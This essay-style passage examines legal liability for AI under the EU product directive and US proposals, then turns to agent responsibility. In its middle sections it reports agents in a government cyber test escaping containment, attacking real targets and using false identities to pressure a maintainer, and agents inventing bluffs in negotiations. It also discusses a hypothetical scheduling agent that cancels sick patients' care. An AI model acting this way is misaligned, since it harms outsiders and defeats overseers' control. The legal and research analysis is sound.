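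Courts must also consider the specific needs of the product's intended users, so a chatbot for teenagers has to be safe for teenagers. This is of limited help to the kidney patient, because the program's users are hospital staff. She has a better argument if she compares the program to a smoke alarm, because when a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, its failure to do so counts towards a finding that it is defective.

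Information is not a product, however. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The correct time was two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A software company might argue that a ranking is also only information, but this looks weak because the program computes the ranking and the hospital books appointments from it. The argument is stronger for a chatbot that gives a wrong answer to a general medical question.

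### Which harms count

The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| What happened | Can the person claim? |
|---|---|
| The kidney patient needs permanent dialysis | Yes, including for lost income |
| A benefits recipient develops depression after a false debt notice | Yes, if doctors certify it and it affects her general health |
| She loses sleep over the notice but has no diagnosis | No |
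| She pays €4,000 that she did not owe | No, because this is purely economic loss |
| A program ranks a man lower because of his ethnicity, but his health does not suffer | No, because discrimination alone does not count |
| A faulty app destroys family photographs that have no backup | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| A faulty app destroys a shopkeeper's business records | No, because the data had a professional use |

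Oddly, the benefits recipient could recover the cost of therapy and the wages she lost while ill, but not the €4,000 that made her ill. Most victims of a European Robodebt would get nothing under the directive and would have to rely on other law, as Australians did when they claimed unjust enrichment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out the same limit for companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, which will be liable for injuries but not for lost money.

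A benefits agency might have two further defences. First, the directive covers only products supplied or put into service in the course of a commercial activity. The recitals include products made for publicly funded services, so a contractor's program should qualify, but a ministry that wrote its own program could argue that it was not acting commercially. Second, a manufacturer is not liable if the defect results from complying with the law. This might protect the maker of a program that accurately applied a harsh rule, such as the Dutch one on childcare benefits, but it would not have helped the officials behind Robodebt, because their averaging had no legal basis.

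Patients whom the American hospital score ranked too low would each have to show that losing a place in the program had damaged their health.

### Proving the claim

The kidney patient must prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, perhaps with the referral letter and her place in the queue, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence such as test results and logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters when the logs run to millions of lines.

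The court must presume that the program was defective if the company withholds this evidence, if the program breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent such harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Failing to keep logs that the law requires counts as breaking a safety rule. But a company that discloses the evidence might avoid the presumption if its program ran exactly as designed.

Legislators added another presumption for complex cases. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, she needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works to establish this difficulty.

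Suppose that of 100 patients like her, 20 end up on permanent dialysis if a specialist sees them promptly, and 70 do if they wait eleven weeks. The delay causes 50 of those 70 cases, so there is a 71 per cent chance that it caused hers. That might not satisfy a court that normally requires a high degree of probability, but it should be enough to show that the delay was a likely cause. The company could still rebut the presumption, for example with scans showing that her kidneys had failed before the letter arrived.

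An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who could be held liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

### How strict the rule really is

The company cannot avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care. But the patient still has to prove that the product was defective, which for software often means showing that the design was not good enough. If a glass bottle explodes, a court can compare it with the thousands that did not. Every copy of a program is the same, so the court has to compare the program with a better design or with what the public expects, and the public may have few expectations of a new kind of program.

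Suppose the company fixes the problem with missed appointments. Its program now wrongly delays ten urgent patients in every 100,000 referrals, experienced nurses would delay 40, and no known design does better. A court could reasonably decide that the public is not entitled to expect perfection. The company would then owe the ten patients nothing, whereas the reservoir's operator, under strict liability, would have to pay for harm that remains after reasonable precautions.

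For the original program, the manufacturer's liability is still stricter under the directive than under negligence law. The patient would not have to show which engineer made the mistake or what the company's managers knew. The next patient's case should be easier, because every copy has the same flaw and the recitals allow a court to find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective.

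Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew or its competitors normally did. The developer of the American hospital score would probably fail this test, because comparing patients' health by race was enough to reveal the bias. The analyst's state of mind, which was decisive for Rosen, would not matter. A company that still controls its program also loses the defence if discoveries after launch make the defect detectable.

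The defence will be harder to judge when a company claims that no existing test could have found a weakness in its neural network. The recital about unexpected behaviour supports liability, but it is not binding, whereas the article containing the defence is. Courts should ask whether a test could have revealed this type of failure, not whether anyone could have predicted the exact output. Otherwise the defence would protect almost every learning system, which the legislators plainly did not want.

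Member states may also depart from the defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to trigger, although the directive does not expressly allow this.

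### Objections from industry and consumer groups

While the directive was being drafted, trade associations for technology and medical-device companies objected that the presumptions would in practice reverse the burden of proof and that disclosure would expose trade secrets. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, asked legislators to reverse the burden openly and abolish the development-risk defence, but they refused both. The consumer groups seem to have the better argument about evidence, since only the company can see how its program behaves, and the company keeps the right to rebut every presumption.

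A more serious worry is that liability could discourage the use of software that is safer than people. Suppose courts held the improved program defective and awarded each of the ten delayed patients €200,000. The company would owe €2 million for every 100,000 referrals, or €20 a referral, and would add this to its price. Nurses would delay 40 patients, but the hospital would pay only for delays caused by negligence. It might choose the nurses because they look cheaper, although they would harm four times as many people. Compensating patients more readily for human errors too would be a better remedy than leaving those harmed by software with nothing.

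### Late national laws

An EU directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, and people generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. The 27 member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws implementing this one. When Reed Smith counted in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken initial steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

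The number has probably risen since. Germany was among the countries furthest along, and Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* on 1 December that its new law would cover apps and AI from 9 December. But Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament as of 4 December. If the kidney patient lived in Vienna, she might have to argue that an Austrian court should interpret the old law to fit the directive, or sue the state for its delay.

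### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped with some of the claims the product directive leaves out. It was designed to work with each country's fault-based rules (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Claimants would still have had to show fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presumed a breach of duty if the defendant refused. Once a claimant had established fault, a court could have presumed that the fault influenced the system's output, if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the harm.

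The kidney patient could have used these rules against the hospital. They might also have helped the man ranked lower because of his ethnicity, or the woman who paid a false debt, where national law compensates such losses. Those claims now depend on national law, without the easier proof these rules would have allowed.

The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, saying that it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (ITPro, *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*). Supporters in the European Parliament blamed pressure from the technology industry for simpler rules (Bird & Bird, *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). Both explanations may be true. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the commissioner Jozef Síkela attributed the failure to "a big reluctance" among national governments. Parliament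 was also divided, and its legal affairs committee declined in December 2025 to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

A July 2025 study for the Parliament had concluded that neither directive was adequate and that high-risk AI needed its own strict liability law (Inside Privacy, *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*). Socialist and Green members renewed the demand for AI liability rules in October 2026. "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in its AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

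Van Sparrentak's comparison is slightly unfair, because the product directive does make software companies liable for injuries on the same terms as makers of chargers. She also wants a new law to cover harm during testing, and her case there is stronger, because the directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service. Kokalari's reply does not address the complaint about compensation. A regulator can fine a company under the AI Act, but the victim may receive nothing, as the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei told Tech Policy Press.

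### State law and the AI LEAD Act in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. States generally impose strict liability for a manufacturing defect, such as one bottle with a cracked neck. For a design defect, many require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, a test close to negligence.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products nationwide. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous product. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it (PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*). Like the European directive, the bill links defects to breaches of safety law. It would also presume that risks are not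 obvious to users under 18 (PolicyRisk), which would make it harder for a company to argue that a teenager should have recognised the danger.

The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says this may be unfair to defendants. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, so states could keep their own remedies.

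Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* against technology-specific statutes of this kind, because general tort law can already deal with AI, and special rules date quickly and favour large companies, which have the most influence over how legislators write them. This objection is stronger against the AI LEAD Act than against the European directive, which extends a general rule about products to software. But under general law, the families in San Francisco are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product, and a short statute could settle that without creating a new kind of liability.

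The AI LEAD Act was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Other proposals have followed. Senate negotiators drafted a federal duty of care for AI companies that would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In October, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on a House bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

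## AI agents: how responsibility changes as systems pursue goals

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. That day Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers, and it replied that customers could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights that would have cost $979.48 with the reduction, and the airline refused a refund.

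In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

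The airline's argument would also have failed if an employee had given the wrong answer, because employers are vicariously liable for what their staff do at work. The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because the chatbot only made a false statement. An AI agent can also book, pay, cancel and send messages, often through steps that nobody chose for it.

### A test that reached real people

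The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran one cyber-security exercise 122 times in July 2026. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents left the simulation and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

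According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the model would start such conduct by itself.

AISI controlled the task, the network and the monitoring. It had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyber-attacks to measure what the models could do. It did not expect agents to attack outsiders. But anyone who sets an agent to break into a simulated network, from a machine connected to the real internet, has reason to expect that it may attack the wrong target. AISI already restricted network access in its other evaluations, so it could easily have done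 so here. It admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Other testers commonly did the same, but that is a weak defence, as it was for the owners of the tugs without radios. If the attack had damaged somebody's computer, the owner would have had a strong negligence claim.

Anthropic trained the model and let AISI use it without the usual filters, but did not control the network. What Anthropic could foresee depends partly on its own records. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One case dated from January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only in August,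 in transcripts that its first search had missed. The company therefore held evidence of the danger six months before AISI's test without knowing it. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, a much bigger job than reading a care agency's weekly list of cancellations, but Anthropic finished it within weeks once it had a reason to look.

The model chose each step and could have stopped and reported that it was stuck. In some runs the prompt wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but the model also went beyond what was permitted in runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone or prohibited it from doing so.

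Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model's written reasoning often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) accordingly attributes the incident partly to poor containment and partly to a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits. This suggests that the developer bears some responsibility, because developers try to produce alignment through training.

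### What would count as intention in a machine

Suppose a clinic gives an AI agent control of its appointment book and tells it to cut running costs by 5 per cent. The clinic receives the same fee for every patient, and its sickest patients need the longest appointments. The agent cancels most of these long appointments. A man with heart failure misses two check-ups and goes into hospital.

In 2018, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a test for intention that doesn't require knowing whether an agent is conscious. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have no reason to choose the same action were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

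| Suppose this were guaranteed anyway | Would the agent still cancel? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 per cent saving | No | It intends the saving, as its end |
| The long appointments stay empty | No | It intends the empty appointments, as a means |
| The man goes into hospital | Yes | His illness is a side effect |

The full definition also covers actions with several aims. If cancelling saves money and shortens the waiting list, the agent might still cancel even if one of these outcomes were guaranteed anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act, and count every outcome in the set as intended.

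Whether an agent intends a harm can depend on its plan. Suppose a clinic's agent cancels a patient's check-ups to get him admitted to a hospital, which would then take over the cost of his care. The agent would stop cancelling once his admission was assured, so it would intend his admission as a means of shifting the cost. If the clinic learned this, it should be far more alarmed than if the agent had merely ignored his illness, even though he would be equally ill in both cases.

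*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, 2024) developed a similar definition for trained systems and used it to infer the intentions of language models from their behaviour. A researcher changes the situation so that an outcome is already assured and checks whether the model's choice changes. For Mythos 5, the researcher would replay the scenario with the code already accepted. If the model then created no false identities, it had created them in the original run to get the code accepted.

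Gervais and Nay offer newer but looser evidence in *The Phantom Agent*. They gave an agent the task of building a small web server, then broke things it needed, such as by removing software or blocking access to files. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it hardly ever simply repeated a failed command. Courts often infer a person's purpose from this sort of persistence. But the experiment never tested what the agent would do if the goal could be reached by other means or had already been reached, so it cannot distinguish what the agent aimed at from side effects.

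A second experiment is more telling. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits that were not in their instructions, without being told to bluff. An invented limit is useful only for getting the other side to concede, so it looks like a means to an end. But the agents could also have been imitating haggling in their training data, and guaranteeing them a good price in advance would help to distinguish the two explanations. An AI coding system set up and ran both experiments and did the first evaluation with little human direction, which is another reason for someone else to repeat them.

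### Whether intention is enough for blame

A fox that works out how to open a henhouse would pass the guarantee test, but nobody thinks it deserves blame. Intention makes conduct purposeful, but blame also seems to require that the agent can understand why its conduct is wrong and let that affect what it does.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also proposed a formula for degrees of blame. It compares the action with each alternative, takes the increase in the probability of harm, and reduces it if the alternative would have cost more:

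blame = (increase in probability) × (*N* − extra cost) ÷ *N*

The agent's score is the highest result for any alternative. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and the smaller it is, the more an alternative's cost lowers the score. Suppose cancelling raises the man's chance of admission from 5 to 25 per cent, and the clinic could instead have renegotiated its supply contracts at an extra cost of $3,000. If *N* is $30,000, the score is 0.20 × 27,000 ÷ 30,000 = 0.18. If *N* is $4,000, the score falls to 0.05.

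The probabilities can be the agent's own or those a reasonable person would have used. If the agent estimated no increase in risk, its own probabilities give a score of zero, while a competent clinic's give 0.18. In this formula, the disagreement over culpable ignorance is about which probabilities to use. The formula is useful for comparing bad choices, but it also assigns a score to any program with probabilities and costs, including many that it would make no sense to resent.

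The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for what they do when the process behind their action lets them regularly recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern others can understand. That process must also be one that would lead them to act on at least some of those reasons, and they must have come to see themselves as fair targets for reactions such as blame from other people.

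The replays by Järviniemi and colleagues are hard to classify on this account. If a person told you that an attack would harm somebody and then carried it out, the case for blame would be unusually clear, even for Rosen, who thought that blame must trace back to someone knowingly doing wrong. But we assume that a person's answer and action come from one point of view, so we can demand that the person reconcile them. A model's answer could come from training on questions about ethics and its conduct from training on finishing tasks, with little connecting the two. The invalid justifications also weaken the case for blame, because a system that recognises a moral reason only when it doesn't conflict with the task has no stable grasp of that reason.

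Conduct that changes with the morally relevant facts would be better evidence. If an agent attacked simulated people but left real ones alone, across many situations it had not encountered in training, it would be responding to the difference between them. It might still be unable to care about that difference, which matters if, as Strawson thought, resentment is a response to another's attitude.

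### Who answers to the clinic's patient

Courts can compensate the man with heart failure without settling these questions. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose two methods that the law already uses for companies and for people whose thoughts are hard to prove. A court can presume that the AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Alternatively, the court can ignore intention and hold the people behind the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

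Ayres and Balkin think the usual reason for considering a defendant's state of mind does not apply to programs. American law protects a speaker who honestly did not know that a statement about a public figure was false, because people afraid of lawsuits would otherwise keep quiet. A program, they argue, has no freedom of speech to protect. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

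That last rule covers the clinic's case. A human scheduler who cancelled a heart patient's check-ups to save money would have been careless, so the clinic cannot avoid liability by automating the job. The clinic could be liable for what the agent did on its behalf or for failing to supervise it. The developer could be liable for careless design or training, and a company that hosts an agent for others must make it reasonably safe.

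The presumption of intention is more troubling. They cite the substantial certainty rule, but their presumption goes much further by treating programs as intending whatever is foreseeable. In the clinic example, it would treat a side effect as an intended injury and perhaps expose a merely careless manager to punitive damages. The objective standard is enough for most claims and avoids this problem.

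Under employer-style vicarious liability, the clinic would be liable however well it had chosen, tested and supervised its agent. But a machine cannot commit a wrong, and the American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats computer programs as instruments of their users, not as legal agents. A court could overcome this problem by asking whether a careful human scheduler would have cancelled the appointments. If not, the clinic would pay, and the patient would not have to find out which manager made which mistake.

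A careful human may not remain the right standard for judging agents. If good agents come to make far fewer errors than people, an agent could match a careful human and still perform badly compared with other agents. Courts would then need to raise the standard, as they do when safety equipment improves.

Gervais and Nay want the law to attribute an agent's conduct to people without making the agent a legal person. They separate three questions: whether the system has legal status, who its conduct should be attributed to, and how insurance or regulation should manage the risk. They would decide whether to treat the conduct as intentional for a given claim by considering how much initiative the system showed, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it was deployed. The clinic's agent chose its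 own method and was deployed in health care among vulnerable patients, so a court would probably treat its conduct as intentional and attribute it to the clinic.

This makes no difference to a negligence claim, but it could matter a great deal if the patient claimed that the clinic had deliberately discriminated against disabled people. The manager never thought about disability, but the agent singled out the sickest patients. It is hard to determine from five unweighted factors whether it did so because they were ill or because they were expensive. Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct may count as intentional for one kind of claim and not for another.

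Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would start from the record of exchanges between the person and the agent. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Under this approach, a court would check whether a person had set an overall objective, whether a chain of steps connected that objective to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent took a risky step without asking.

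If the agent is still pursuing the user's objective, as it was in Davos, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, who receives a goal and chooses the means. People who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' methods, so liability should move to whoever built or deployed an agent with so few limits. If the agent has abandoned the objective, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", the old legal term for leaving the employer's business to pursue one's own. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable.

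The clinic's agent never left its objective, so it falls on the contractor side of this line. That result is appropriate for Heyneman, a private user who could hardly have predicted a sponsorship deal, but much less so for a clinic, which could argue that it had only asked for savings. Gervais and Nay reach nearly the opposite conclusion because they think anyone who delegates broad discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it.

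Their view seems better for organisations with duties to vulnerable people. English courts already make an exception to the contractor rule for such cases. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court held that hiring a contractor for a pupil's swimming lesson did not necessarily discharge the school's duty to the pupil. Patients are another standard example. Yao's rule could still apply between the clinic and the developer after the patient receives compensation.

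Yao also proposes a standard for developers, under which an agent should get confirmation before any risky act, show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still doing what the user wants, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the records are missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the case of the company that controlled them. The tribunal in Moffatt's case made a similar assumption when Air Canada produced no evidence of what its reduced fare would have been. Confirmation would help the clinic's patients only if somebody read the requests, and Yao concedes that users may get used to clicking through them.

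In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse illegal acts even when users order them, and that the law could impose duties on agents without giving them rights. An agent built this way might have rejected the cancellations as unlawful discrimination or as abandonment of patients, which would have been better than compensating people after the harm. But the duty of reasonable care is vague, so the agent would have to predict what a court would decide, and plenty of harmful scheduling is legal. The AISI replays also suggest that a model may perform an act even when it can correctly identify the act as harmful to people.

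Legal personhood would let the patient sue the agent itself. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good the damage they caused. Supporters point out that companies are already legal persons despite having no minds, and that an agent with its own assets or insurance would give victims an obvious defendant. Thomas Buocz and Iris Eisenberger, whom Gervais and Nay discuss, regard personhood as just a bundle of legal rules, to be judged by their effects. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems able to own property and make contracts would have more reason to cooperate with people.

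The rules matter most when an agent doesn't have enough money to cover the harm it causes. Suppose the clinic's agent has a fund of $100,000 and harms ten patients, who lose $50,000 each. If only the agent is liable, each patient receives $10,000, and the clinic has an incentive to keep the fund small. If the clinic remains liable for the rest, the patients are fully paid, but making the agent a legal person has added little. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Gervais and Nay note that in several American states the law already allows an AI system to run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight, so the danger exists even without a new legal status for AI.

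The proposals differ most when the clinic has been careful. Suppose it tested the agent, limited its permissions and checked its work, and the agent still found a way to cancel the man's check-ups.

| Approach | Who would pay him |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care by the people behind the agent | Perhaps nobody |
| Vicarious liability | The clinic, if a careful human scheduler would not have cancelled |
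| Gervais and Nay's attribution | The clinic, because the agent acted within the job it was given |
| Yao's framework | The developer, if it supplied an agent that did not ask before risky steps |
| Law-following design | Whoever other rules make liable |
| Personhood | The agent's fund, until it is empty |

Vicarious liability looks the most useful of these for the patient, because it can apply even when everyone took reasonable care, and it doesn't depend on a theory of machine minds. Where the European directive applies, he could also claim against the developer for a defective product.

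California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, as Yao explains. A Californian clinic could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the man would have gone into hospital anyway, or that somebody else was more at fault. The law removes a defence but creates no new liability, so a patient with no evidence of carelessness may still lose. It also does not stop jurors from shifting the machine's share of the fault to the victim, as some mock jurors did.

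### From running the system to releasing it

As systems do more on their own, the human mistakes that matter tend to happen earlier. If a clerk cancels the heart patient's check-ups by hand, the clerk and whoever gave the order are the obvious people to blame. If a scheduling program proposes the cancellations and a manager approves them, the choice of the program's target matters as much as how carefully the manager reviewed its proposals. If an agent cancels them, it may be that nobody saw the cancellation, and the main human decisions were to train the agent in a certain way, give it access to the appointment book, and let it run without a limit.

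Suppose the agent makes 1,000 booking decisions a day. Checking each for two minutes would take more than 33 hours, so it would be unfair to blame the manager for not checking them all. But she could have capped the number of cancellations, required a nurse's approval for anyone with a serious illness, or compared the sickest patients' cancellation rate with everyone else's each week. The weekly comparison takes minutes and would have exposed the problem even if each cancellation had looked reasonable on its own.

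AISI's mistakes were of this earlier kind. No staff member approved the attack on the software project, but people had decided to leave the network open and rely on general security monitoring, which flagged the out-of-bounds activity three days after it began. AISI now plans to watch such tests as they run and to justify internet access each time.

Gervais and Nay think blame can grow at this earlier stage as evidence accumulates. A company that releases an agent into health care knowing that such agents keep working around obstacles and sometimes deceive is aware of a serious risk, and may be reckless if it has no safeguards. A company that deliberately avoids testing its agent may also be reckless, because criminal courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. This seems right for a large developer. But a small clinic may only be able to ask the seller for evidence, so more of the fault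 shifts to the developer, as it did with the hospital risk score.

Responsibility never shifts entirely away from the person using the agent. If the manager reads the agent's plan, sees whose appointments it will cancel and lets it continue, she is to blame in the ordinary way. How she words the instruction also matters. "Cut costs without cancelling anyone's treatment" is an easy precaution, although AISI's experience suggests that nobody should depend on wording alone.

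### What a system would need to answer for itself

An AI agent does not become responsible for harm just by getting better at pursuing goals. It could still lack what blame requires, as a very clever fox would. The philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that we should not rule out that an AI system could be responsible, because we already hold some non-human agents responsible, such as companies, states and other organised groups.

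A group can have a position that most of its members reject. Suppose a clinic's three directors agree to cancel the long appointments only if the clinic would otherwise run out of money and the patients can safely wait. The first director believes both things, the second believes only the first, and the third believes only the second. Two of the three accept each condition, so a board that votes on the conditions separately will cancel the appointments, even though two directors oppose cancelling them. The decision belongs to the board in a way that it doesn't belong to most of the directors, so it begins to make sense to blame the board as well as its members.

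Under List's conditions for responsibility, an agent must face choices that matter morally, be able to judge right and wrong with access to the relevant evidence, and have enough control to act on those judgements. These conditions do not require a biological body, and List thinks a suitably organised company can meet them and an AI system might. He also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability. The clinic's agent makes choices that matter and controls the appointment book. Nothing in the example suggests that it can judge whether saving money justifies leaving a man without care, so under List's proposal the clinic or the developer would have to accept liability before the agent was switched on.

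The comparison with companies is imperfect because a company contains people who understand what it has done, can feel ashamed of it and can change its rules, while an AI agent does not. Some philosophers think a company is responsible only because those people are. It is also hard to say which agent to hold responsible when thousands of copies run at once and the developer replaces them all a few months later. Censuring an old version would be pointless unless its replacement could accept the criticism as applying to itself.

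AI agents might have legal duties before they can be blamed. The law could require an agent to refuse illegal orders, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, while leaving people to answer for its failures. The agent would have to behave reliably but would not need to feel remorse. To be blamed, it would also need a settled grasp of moral reasons that shows in what it does, and perhaps some way for other people's resentment to matter to it. Even then, the clinic's manager would keep her share of the blame, just as she would if she had given the same appointment book and order to a human colleague who was known to put targets before patients.
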